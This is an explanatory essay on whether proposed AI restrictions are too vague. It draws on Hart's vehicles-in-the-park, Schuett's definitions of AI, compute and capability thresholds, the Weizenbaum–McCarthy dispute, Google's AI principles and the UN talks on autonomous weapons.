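# The charge of vagueness against proposed AI restrictions

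## What it means to call a rule vague

Vagueness is a common objection to proposed limits on artificial intelligence (AI). When a legislature, a treaty conference or an AI company proposes that some system not be built or released, or that it stay under human control, opponents answer that nobody can tell what the words require. They argue that developers could not obey such a limit, officials could not enforce it, and legislators would be voting for something they do not understand. Critics have raised this objection for half a century, from a 1976 dispute over what computers should not do to the laws, treaties and lawsuits of 2026. People who want tighter limits raise it too, because they worry that a loosely worded promise leaves a company free to do as it likes.

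Whether the charge is fair depends a lot on what the critic means by "vague". People use the word for several faults that need different fixes.

### Vagueness and its look-alikes

In the narrow sense philosophers use, a term is vague when it has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "tall". A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't settle the question. Psychologists have found borderline cases for "vehicle" too. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments from 1978 in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is one, and some changed their own earlier answers.

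Being vague is different from being hard to measure. If a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, calculating his body mass index may settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a relative borderline case, because the question is clear and only the means of answering it fall short. In an absolute borderline case, no inquiry would help, because the question itself is incomplete. Both kinds occur in AI rules. Finding out whether a model explains some laboratory procedure correctly nine times out of ten may require expensive testing, but there is an answer. Whether a person with two semesters of college biology is a "novice" may have no answer until somebody stipulates one, and more testing would not help.

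A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Child" can mean anybody's offspring, including a sixty-year-old, or it can mean a young person. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which she meant, but "young person" is still vague, because ordinary English sets no exact age at which childhood ends. A legislature can choose an age, such as eighteen, but it is then creating a new boundary. In AI policy, "release" is ambiguous. It can mean publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, or letting customers send the model questions over the internet. A drafter can remove this ambiguity with one sentence in a definitions section.

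A general term can be precise even though it covers many things. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. But in everyday speech, according to the encyclopedia, "vague" often just means "too general", which probably causes much of the confusion.

A rule can also be overbroad, meaning that it clearly covers things it should not. (The word has a narrower technical sense in US free-speech law.) "Nobody may distribute software that produces text" is easy to apply but would outlaw word processors. Critics of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, have often made this kind of complaint. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) wanted a narrower definition of an "AI system" so that the law would be better targeted and cost the European economy less. Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) repeated an old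 concern that the Act would cover "virtually all software". If that concern were right, a software company would know that the Act covered it.

If a critic would still object after the drafters replaced the disputed phrase with an exact one of the same reach, such as "any program that runs on a computer", the objection is to the rule's breadth, not its vagueness. A rule can also be strict without being vague. A ban on training any model with more than 10^20 arithmetic operations would be clear, and it would shut down most of the industry. A developer who calls such a ban "vague" is objecting to its burden. Critics may prefer the word anyway because it sounds like an offer to help with the drafting and lets them avoid taking a position on the rule's aim.

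### Vehicles in the park

No amount of drafting will eliminate every borderline case. The standard illustration comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra.

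Hart was arguing against the legal realists, who held that legal rules settle far less than lawyers pretend. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought many realists had spent too long studying difficult appeals. Clear cases rarely reach an appeal court, so anyone who studies only appeals will overestimate how unclear the law is. A critic can make the same mistake with an AI bill. Ten puzzles about its wording show that the bill, like every bill, has a penumbra of unclear cases, but not how much of what developers do falls inside it.

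In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) called this feature of rules "open texture" and argued that we should not want to get rid of it entirely. Lawmakers work under two handicaps. The first is "relative ignorance of fact", meaning that they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is "relative indeterminacy of aim", meaning that they have not decided what they want done about an unforeseen case until it turns up. The people who banned cars from the park chose quiet over driving, but they never weighed quiet against a child's electric toy car because nobody thought of one. A legislature can fix the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, but it then settles such questions "in the dark" and will sometimes have to exclude things it would have been happy to allow.

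Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought that even the core depends on purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked what happens if local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary, but it threatens neither the quiet nor the strollers. His second example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed 3 a.m. train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Read literally, the law applies to the passenger but not to the man with the blanket. The meaning of "sleep" is clear in both cases, but it doesn't match the nuisance the law was meant to prevent.

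Hart thought that firm rules work well in some areas. A legislature can forbid killing outright because very few circumstances change anyone's mind about it, and those few, such as self-defence, can be listed as exceptions. AI restrictions vary a good deal in how well they suit firm rules. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help an amateur build a biological weapon, so most of the difficulty is not knowing the facts. For rules about how much control a human should keep over a weapon, the aim itself is unsettled, and experiments cannot settle it.

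### When to fix the line in advance

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule uses a number or a list to set out in advance what is allowed, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A standard is deliberately vaguer. It refers to a quality, such as "reasonable care", and leaves its application to later judgment.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people deciding how to act have to predict what a court would say, and the court then has to work out the content as well. If writing the rule costs R more than writing the standard, and each later decision under the rule costs s less, the rule costs less overall once there are more than R/s decisions. A speed limit is therefore worth writing because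 it applies to millions of drivers, while for a kind of accident that happens once a decade, it makes more sense to let a court decide afterward.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. He also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex it is. Both rules and standards can be simple or complex. Rules are often criticised for catching the wrong cases, but this may be partly because they are simple, which drafters could change with some effort, rather than because their content is set in advance.

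This calculation gives no clear answer for advanced AI. Few companies train the most capable models, and the technology changes quickly, which favours waiting to specify the details. But a lawsuit would settle what a standard means only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a biological attack. Hart describes an intermediate arrangement in which a legislature sets a broad standard, such as "safe systems of work", and an expert agency turns it into detailed rules for each industry before any penalties apply. The vague phrase stays in the statute, but companies don't have to guess what it means.

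### Testing the definitions of AI

The term "AI" itself is an obvious candidate for the charge, and the legal scholar Jonas Schuett examined it systematically. Schuett (2019), in *A Legal Definition of AI*, set out five requirements for a legal definition:

- It should cover everything that the regulatory goal calls for and nothing else.
- It should be precise, so that a given case either meets it or doesn't.
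- People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, at least in principle.
- Courts, officials and companies should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have.
- It should last, without constant updating.

He regards the first three as legally binding in at least some jurisdictions and the other two as good practice. He then tests three well-known definitions against the list. John McCarthy, who introduced the term, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A calculator achieves goals, so it would seem to count. The definition also replaces one difficult word, "intelligence", with another, "goal", and it makes AI a field of study, while regulators want to regulate products. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines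 AI through agents that select the action expected to maximize some measure of performance. No system always picks the ideal action, so it is unclear how often one must do so to count. The Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation, looks more exact, but it leaves out self-driving cars, and a court could hardly stage one for every case. Its results can also be disputed, as they were when a chatbot's backers announced a pass in 2014.

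Schuett concluded that definitions of AI are "highly over-inclusive" and that most are "highly vague". He treats these as separate faults, which many critics do not. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers a calculator, and vague if it leaves unclear which actions count as ideal.

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the later version of the paper, which a law journal published in 2023, Schuett argues that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is too near the extreme for the usual reply, that courts handle imprecise words all the time, to settle the matter. Leaving the term to judges would change who has to define it without making it easier to define. He proposes that lawmakers name the risk that worries them, find the property of a system that causes it, and define that property instead of AI. The property could be how the system was built, what people use it for, or what it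 can do. He thought capabilities lend themselves to precise definition, and his example was the ability to sense and manipulate physical surroundings. That definition is precise enough, but it covers vending machines as well as industrial robots, and other capabilities are much harder to define.

### One aim in four wordings

Hardly anyone opposes the aim "do not release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon", but nearly every word needs a more precise definition before the aim can serve as a restriction. "Could" might refer to ordinary use or to use after a determined user has got around the safeguards. "Help" might mean more help than a search engine gives, or more than last year's model gave.

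| Version | Draft wording | Who can tell whether they comply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Take reasonable care not to release a model that significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon. | In clear cases, everyone. Otherwise a court or regulator, afterwards. |
| Capability test | Do not release a model if novices using it complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet. | A developer that can pay for the trial, some months later. |
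| Compute number | Do not release a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. | The developer, before training starts. |
| Cost figure | Do not release a model that cost more than $100 million to train. | The developer's accountants, once they know which costs count. |

**The standard** stays closest to the aim because its words describe the danger itself. On paper, it covers every dangerous model and no harmless one, but people can make mistakes when they apply it. A company may hold back a harmless model for fear of a lawsuit, or convince itself that a dangerous one is safe to release. Company safety policies show how the second mistake could happen. OpenAI sets its "High" capability threshold at capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside grading of such policies,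 gave OpenAI 25% for third-party validation of its risk models because the company's own safety group approves them.

**The capability test** replaces judgment with an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory working on tasks that model the production of a virus. Of the 77 people who had the internet and the leading language models of the time, four (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, so those models pass the test under the draft wording.

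A slightly different pass mark would have changed the verdict. The group with models got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that model access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that range extends above 2, the same models would have failed under a law that required developers to show that a model less than doubles a novice's chances. The choice of tasks matters even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems and found those with models 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both experiments use a fair interpretation of "help a novice", so the drafter has to choose between them, and a precise test can make that choice look like a technical detail.

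Trial results also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the laboratory trial's transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A developer that relied on the old trial to clear a new model could easily be wrong, and repeating an eight-week study for every release is slow. The test also leaves out scientists. In September 2026 CBS News reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had blocked scientists whose work could support biological weapons development. A model that gave beginners no help but gave such scientists a great deal would pass the test. Improving the test would not fix this, because the aim mentioned only novices.

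Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is an easily measured proxy for danger. A developer can estimate it from its chips and how long they will run. The research group Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

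*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a line works only if models below it stay harmless. Developers also have ways to stay below it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding an existing model, and letting a model do much more computation when it answers. A small model with specialist biology training could be Fuller's man with the blanket, a danger that the wording misses. The dozing passenger would be a huge model whose developer had removed what it knew about pathogens. The line will also catch more and more harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as its example of how a proxy can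 go wrong, and says any threshold in law should be open to change. Probably no number can satisfy both that requirement and Schuett's wish for definitions that last.

Lawmakers generally use the number to decide who has further duties, such as testing, because using it as an outright ban would be absurd. *Beyond Training* defends it as a first screen.

**The cost threshold** has a precedent in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that used a figure of $100 million. Legislators are more familiar with money than with computing operations, but cost is a less direct measure of danger. Two companies could train identical models and be treated differently because one bought its chips for less. The threshold would cover an expensive video generator but not a cheap model that is good at virology. As training gets cheaper, increasingly capable models fall below a cost threshold, whereas the opposite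 happens with a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns of a related problem, that thresholds based on company size can miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover a large firm that is only trying AI out. It also advises against using compute alone.

Each step from the standard towards the cost figure makes compliance easier to check but weakens the connection with biological weapons. A drafter who answers the charge of vagueness with a number should therefore expect critics to call the number arbitrary, and they will often be right. An arbitrary number may still be acceptable if the models that cross it then face a better test.

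### Too vague to obey, too vague to bind

One version of the charge comes from those a restriction would bind, who say it is too vague to obey. A company cannot plan how to meet a "reasonable care" standard if it learns what the phrase required only when it loses in court, and it may give up harmless products to be safe. EU law addresses this problem through its principle of legal certainty, and US courts can strike down a law under the void-for-vagueness doctrine if it leaves ordinary people guessing at its meaning.

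People who want protection say that a restriction is too vague to bind. If a company promises to withhold models that "significantly" increase a risk, but decides for itself what counts as significant, it can release nearly any model without breaking that promise.

The same wording can attract either complaint, depending mostly on who decides the borderline cases. If OpenAI's phrase about existing risk vectors were in a criminal statute, with a prosecutor to interpret it, developers would say they could not know what it forbids. When the company interprets the phrase in its own policy, outsiders have reason to object. Both groups may well ask for a numerical threshold but disagree about where to set it. Developers could easily obey a threshold high enough to exclude every model now on sale, but it would not restrict any of those models.

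## Early ethical limits: Weizenbaum's in 1976 and Google's in 2018

The 1976 dispute grew out of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published ten years earlier. The simple program imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed back into questions. In *Weizenbaum book*, a review he sent to the New York Times, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) reported that Weizenbaum wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* because people had treated ELIZA as "an empathic companion". Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, was more hopeful, and had suggested with two colleagues in 1966 that a computer might one day handle several hundred patients an hour.

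### Two kinds of work to leave alone

In the last chapter of the book, Weizenbaum described two kinds of computer application that he thought people should avoid. The first kind, which he called "obscene", included connecting a computer to an animal's brain, and any project that put a computer in a role calling for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". His main example was psychotherapy. He thought using a computer for it would be immoral even if it were technically feasible, so his objection didn't depend on the machine doing it badly.

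The second kind had "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and his example was speech recognition. This limit was softer, because Weizenbaum allowed for projects that met a pressing human need and had been thought through very carefully. His more general rule, which The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes, was that people should not now give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody could yet make them wise. Better technology could lift that limit, but not the one on respect, understanding and love.

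All of these limits have clear cases. Therapy plainly calls for understanding, and running a payroll doesn't. The work of schoolteachers, probation officers and bank helpline staff falls in between. Watching the helpline staff for a month would not show whether their job "involves" respect in Weizenbaum's sense, so the first limit is vague.

The main problem with the second limit is that it is too broad. People can rarely foresee all of an invention's side effects, and many of those effects are hard to undo once people depend on the invention. Speech recognition is also an odd example, since Weizenbaum did foresee the effect that worried him, which was that governments would use it to listen in on telephone calls.

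### "Vehement and vague"

John McCarthy ran the Stanford laboratory that housed Colby's therapy program, as the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* recounts. Weizenbaum's book also criticised him personally, for suggesting that judges know nothing that people couldn't tell a computer. The best-known line of McCarthy's hostile 1976 review, *An Unreasonable Book*, is "When moralizing is both vehement and vague, it invites authoritarian abuse". He expected the abuse to come from existing authorities or new political movements, and he worried that "activist bureaucrats" could interpret the word "obscene" however they liked.

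The argument applies only to rules that are both vehement and vague. A ban on murder is vehement, but everyone knows roughly what it covers. "Reasonable care" is vague, but a driver who falls short of it has only been careless, and she can argue the point in court. If a university forbids research that "dehumanizes" people, somebody has to decide whether a program that interviews psychiatric patients does that, and the word gives so little guidance that the decision will depend on that person's own views. The researcher can't point to anything in the rule that clears him, and colleagues may hesitate to defend him because the accusation is a moral one. An unclear moral ban therefore gives power to whoever interprets it, perhaps much more than its supporters intended.

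This is a good argument, but it applies better to a university committee than to Weizenbaum, who left the decision to each scientist. McCarthy also easily saw that the first limit ruled out Colby's program. He and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether machine therapy was wrong, and a sharper definition of "understanding" would not have brought them closer to agreement.

McCarthy also reviewed the book for *Physics Today*. Daniel Greenberger's letter to the editor, *Book-review complaint* (1977), compared this to "letting the wolf tend the sheep", because the book attacked McCarthy's own work. Greenberger was right about the conflict of interest, but that doesn't answer the argument about interpreters.

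### Weizenbaum's answer

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (April 1976), Weizenbaum answered McCarthy's review point by point, often angrily. McCarthy had attributed Weizenbaum's views to "new left" politics, and Weizenbaum replied that the word "commie" used to serve the same purpose.

Weizenbaum wrote that people who know who they are don't need to ask what they should do. McCarthy called this menacing because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it to a particular case. Weizenbaum found that reading "extremely puzzling". He had been complaining that people constantly ask experts for moral guidance, and his point was that "no priesthood is ever necessary".

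If everyone applies Weizenbaum's limit according to their own conscience, no official gains any power from it, which answers McCarthy's fear of a rule that would bind people arbitrarily. But the limit then can't restrain anyone whose conscience permits the work, as Colby's evidently did.

Weizenbaum was more specific about therapy. A lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, he wrote, but it harms both the patient and the surgeon. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would do great damage to the culture. Readers can ask whether a teaching program or a helpline has the same effect on how people see themselves, and researchers could interview users to find out.

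Weizenbaum did not really leave the question open to evidence. He could not see how such a system could cure people in a "sufficiently encompassing" sense, so a patient who felt better would probably not have changed his mind. He also conceded that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient while operating, and that many other situations call for a similar attitude. He asked that the surgeon remain aware of the whole person "somewhere in his inner being", which nobody else can inspect. In the reply, he explains the reason for the limit well enough but says little about where it falls.

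Weizenbaum also gave reasons for objecting to speech recognition research. He had written that its chief sponsor, the Defense Department, saw it as a step toward "a fully automated battlefield", and that large organisations would use speech recognition for snooping once they had it. He denied having written that the department paid for the research in order to snoop on telephone calls. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was already using computers to sort through intercepted cable and telex traffic. This is decent evidence that the danger was real, but it doesn't help anyone decide which other inventions are dangerous in the same way.

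### Other reviewers in 1976

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more sympathetic in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He recommended the book for discussion but complained that it described the evils in "vague language", though he added that perhaps no other language would do. He called the guidelines "certainly incomplete" and thought they expressed Weizenbaum's own subjective criteria. He also doubted that conscience could make up for what they left out. Nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, he wrote, so we don't necessarily feel safer knowing that the person has consulted it.

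Some of his other objections had little to do with vagueness. He thought the limit on unforeseeable side effects was too broad, because it would cover "almost anything interesting enough to be applied in the next century". He also found the principle that nobody should treat a person as less than a whole person too broad, because elections deliberately treat voters as anonymous. And he thought that guidelines like these, "even when precise", overlooked the value of finding out what computers can do.

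Buchanan was also troubled that Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop dangerous research. He objected that the public and legislators could not make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons. Stated reasons also make a restriction clearer, because they are often the only help a reader has with a borderline case. Fuller's memorial truck, for example, looks harmless only to someone who knows the purpose of the ban on vehicles.

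Buchanan found a more practical test in the book, though he said Weizenbaum gave it only indirectly. Under this test, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. Buchanan added that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning. An outsider could check most of this. But passing this test would not resolve Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy, because a psychiatrist might understand a therapy program perfectly and be ready to overrule it while the patient still felt like an object.

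Lederberg did not share "Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous", because he doubted that their effects could be foreseen. He too used the example of speech recognition, which might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible but might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. Even with an exact definition of "dangerous", he would have been unsure which innovations it covered. By September 1976 he had revised his review, partly in response to Weizenbaum's comments, but McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his, according to a message from Weizenbaum (1976) to Buchanan.

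All three reviewers worked on AI at Stanford, so they were hardly neutral. But the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), who reread the book more than forty years later, also found its argument sweeping and contradictory.

### Google's four refusals

Weizenbaum had wanted computer scientists to find the courage to say no. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Seven of them were aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Pichai then listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue.

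| What Google would not pursue | Qualifier | A case it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | "overall harm" | A product that hurts some people but, in Google's view, helps many more |
| Weapons, and other technologies meant mainly to injure people | "principal purpose" | Software that sorts drone footage, which an air force then uses to choose targets |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | "internationally accepted norms" | Bulk data collection of a kind that many governments practise |
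| Technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights | "widely accepted principles" | A right that some large countries reject |

Reporters and campaigners soon called these qualifiers loopholes, and each has a different fault. "Overall harm" leaves the weighing to Google, which promised to proceed with a risky technology only where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. "Principal purpose" clearly rules out a missile guidance system, but most AI software has many uses, and a supplier can nearly always describe the main one as peaceful. "Norms" is ambiguous as well as vague, because it can mean what governments usually do or what they agree they ought to do, and in surveillance these differ widely.

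The new wording arguably allowed Project Maven. Google had described its work there as non-offensive, and software for labelling objects in video does not have injury as its principal purpose. A Google representative nevertheless told The Verge that the company would not have taken the project on if the principles had existed, because it was too close for comfort. Employees could welcome that, but it meant that the decision depended on Google's judgment at the time rather than on the wording of the principles.

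The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the principles but wanted independent outsiders to review whether Google kept to them. Google set up an external advisory council in March 2019 but dissolved it about a week later, after protests over the choice of members. McCarthy had worried about who would get to interpret a vague limit, and in this case Google interpreted the limits on its own work.

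Still, the principles seem to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google commits to "appropriate human oversight" in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Some of the vaguest wording of 2018 therefore survived,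 but it now describes how Google intends to work and is no longer a reason to refuse anything.

Google's deletion of the list is some evidence against the view that it ruled nothing out, since Google could have kept an empty promise without limiting what it did. The deletion also shows that better drafting would not have been enough, because Google could have deleted an exact ban on weapons just as easily. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

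### Too abstract to guide or bind

Google's list was one of many. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Most mentioned transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed widely on what those words meant and how to put them into practice.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that this agreement was partly an illusion. People can all endorse "fairness" because each has a different idea of it. A bank might take it to mean approving loans at the same rate for two groups, and a customer might take it to mean giving equally reliable borrowers the same answer. Those requirements can conflict, and the principle provides no way to choose between them.

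Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, which also relies on a few broad principles, such as doing no harm. Doctors can apply these principles because they share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and boards that can take away a licence. AI developers have much less of this. On his account, the wording of the principles is a fairly small part of the problem, since medical principles are no more exact.

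Luke Munn went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022). He called the principles meaningless because their terms are contested or incoherent, isolated because the industry and the universities that train its staff mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. He also thought they did harm by diverting money and effort from work such as auditing. Only the first complaint is about vagueness, and more precise wording would not create a penalty for breaking a principle.

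One experiment gives the sceptics some support. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from the workplace. Some had first seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, but their answers did not observably differ from the others'. Reading a code once before a survey is a weak intervention, though, so the result is little evidence of how a code affects people whose managers train them in it for years.

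Defenders reply that general principles are a first stage, because people have to agree roughly on what matters before anyone can write detailed rules, and demanding those rules at the outset might mean getting nothing. In a 2019 paper, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues called principles a valuable starting point and said the next task was to work out what to do when they conflict. This resembles Hart's arrangement, in which an agency turns a broad standard into detailed rules. AI policy has moved from principle to rule at least once. An expert group advising the European Commission listed human oversight among its ethical requirements in 2019, and the AI Act later made it a legal duty for the makers of high-risk systems.

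The reply holds only if someone later makes the limits more exact, though. Google had almost seven years to do this for its four refusals, but it withdrew them instead.

Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), accepted that principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules. She thought their main value was their influence on the culture of a field, including what its members expect of one another. This fits the case of Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who resigned in August 2018 over a plan for a censored search engine in China. He told The Intercept that the plan broke Google's promise about international law and human rights, one of the vaguest items on its list of principles. Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project, though it is hard to know how much the principles influenced that decision.

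## Autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control" at the United Nations

Governments have spent more than twelve years working on a treaty to limit weapons that pick out and attack targets on their own. Experts first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2014. Governments disagreed for most of that time about what an autonomous weapon is and how much control people should keep over one. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

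### A single state can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It is a framework to which states add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the newest protocol dates from 2003.

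The consensus rule makes the charge of vagueness much more powerful in Geneva than in a parliament, where a majority can decide that a definition is good enough and vote. A state that doesn't want a treaty can block one by objecting that the definition is unclear, and it can always find borderline cases to raise because every rule has some. Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps the big military powers in the negotiations, and that a treaty without them would not restrain the armies most likely to build these weapons.

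After three years of informal meetings, the states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but a review conference in December 2021 produced little beyond a decision to keep talking. In 2023 the states gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed them to discuss the contents of a treaty without agreeing to have one.

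The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote and kept revising a "rolling text". In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). More than 70 countries had taken that view by the end of the March 2026 session.

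### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since the 1990s, circles an area until it picks up an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of signal, but not the particular radar. The Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon under some governments' definitions but not others.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does it cover the Harpy? |
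|---|---|---|
| UK military doctrine, 2011 | It understands the higher-level intent behind its orders. | No |
| US directive, 2012 | Once switched on, it selects and engages targets with no further human action. | Yes |
| Chinese position paper, 2018 | It is lethal, runs without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways people did not expect. | No |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | It identifies, selects and engages a target, and no human operator steps in to do any of this. | Probably |

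*So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to the US directive. Conn (2016) points out in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that this definition is less simple than it looks, because it also includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The British definition was so strict that no existing weapon met it, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee asked the government to align it with other countries' definitions.

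A weapon must have every feature on China's list to meet its definition. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under this definition the offer was modest, because hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not stop and that killed regardless of the target.

Most of this disagreement is about which weapons a definition should cover. "Understands" is a vague word, but nobody thinks the Harpy understands anything, so the British definition clearly excludes it. States that own such weapons have an obvious reason to prefer a definition that covers only future machines. They can also reasonably defend it on the grounds that armed forces have used some of these systems for decades and the law of war already applies to them.

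A smaller dispute concerned the word "identify". Suppose an officer tells a drone that the trucks in a certain convoy belong to the enemy, and the drone decides which trucks to hit and when. The drone selects and engages targets, but a person arguably identified them. If a weapon must perform all three functions to count as autonomous, this drone might not qualify. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that the chair restored "identify" in the version of the text he presented that January, and tried to address this problem with a new subparagraph saying that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Some observers thought this was not enough.

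States also argued about "lethal", a word that was in the group's name from the start. Taken literally, it could exclude a weapon that blinds people or destroys an empty hospital. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) did not exclude a weapon from the characterization just because someone could use it without killing anyone. Diplomats were still debating "lethality" in September 2026, according to a Reuters report by Olivia Le Poidevin.

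### The wording of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report describes an autonomous weapons system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari compares the new wording with earlier drafts, which required the components to be "functionally integrated". That phrase excluded equipment that only supports a weapon. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not part of the weapon. The chair said the new wording had much the same meaning but avoided terms that delegations might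 interpret differently.

Sari doubts that it means the same. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. All of these parts are "operating together", at least briefly. Since the test is what the combination is *capable* of, Sari thinks a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Its owner might then have to put it through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari does not call this breadth a flaw, but says it is unclear whether anyone intended it.

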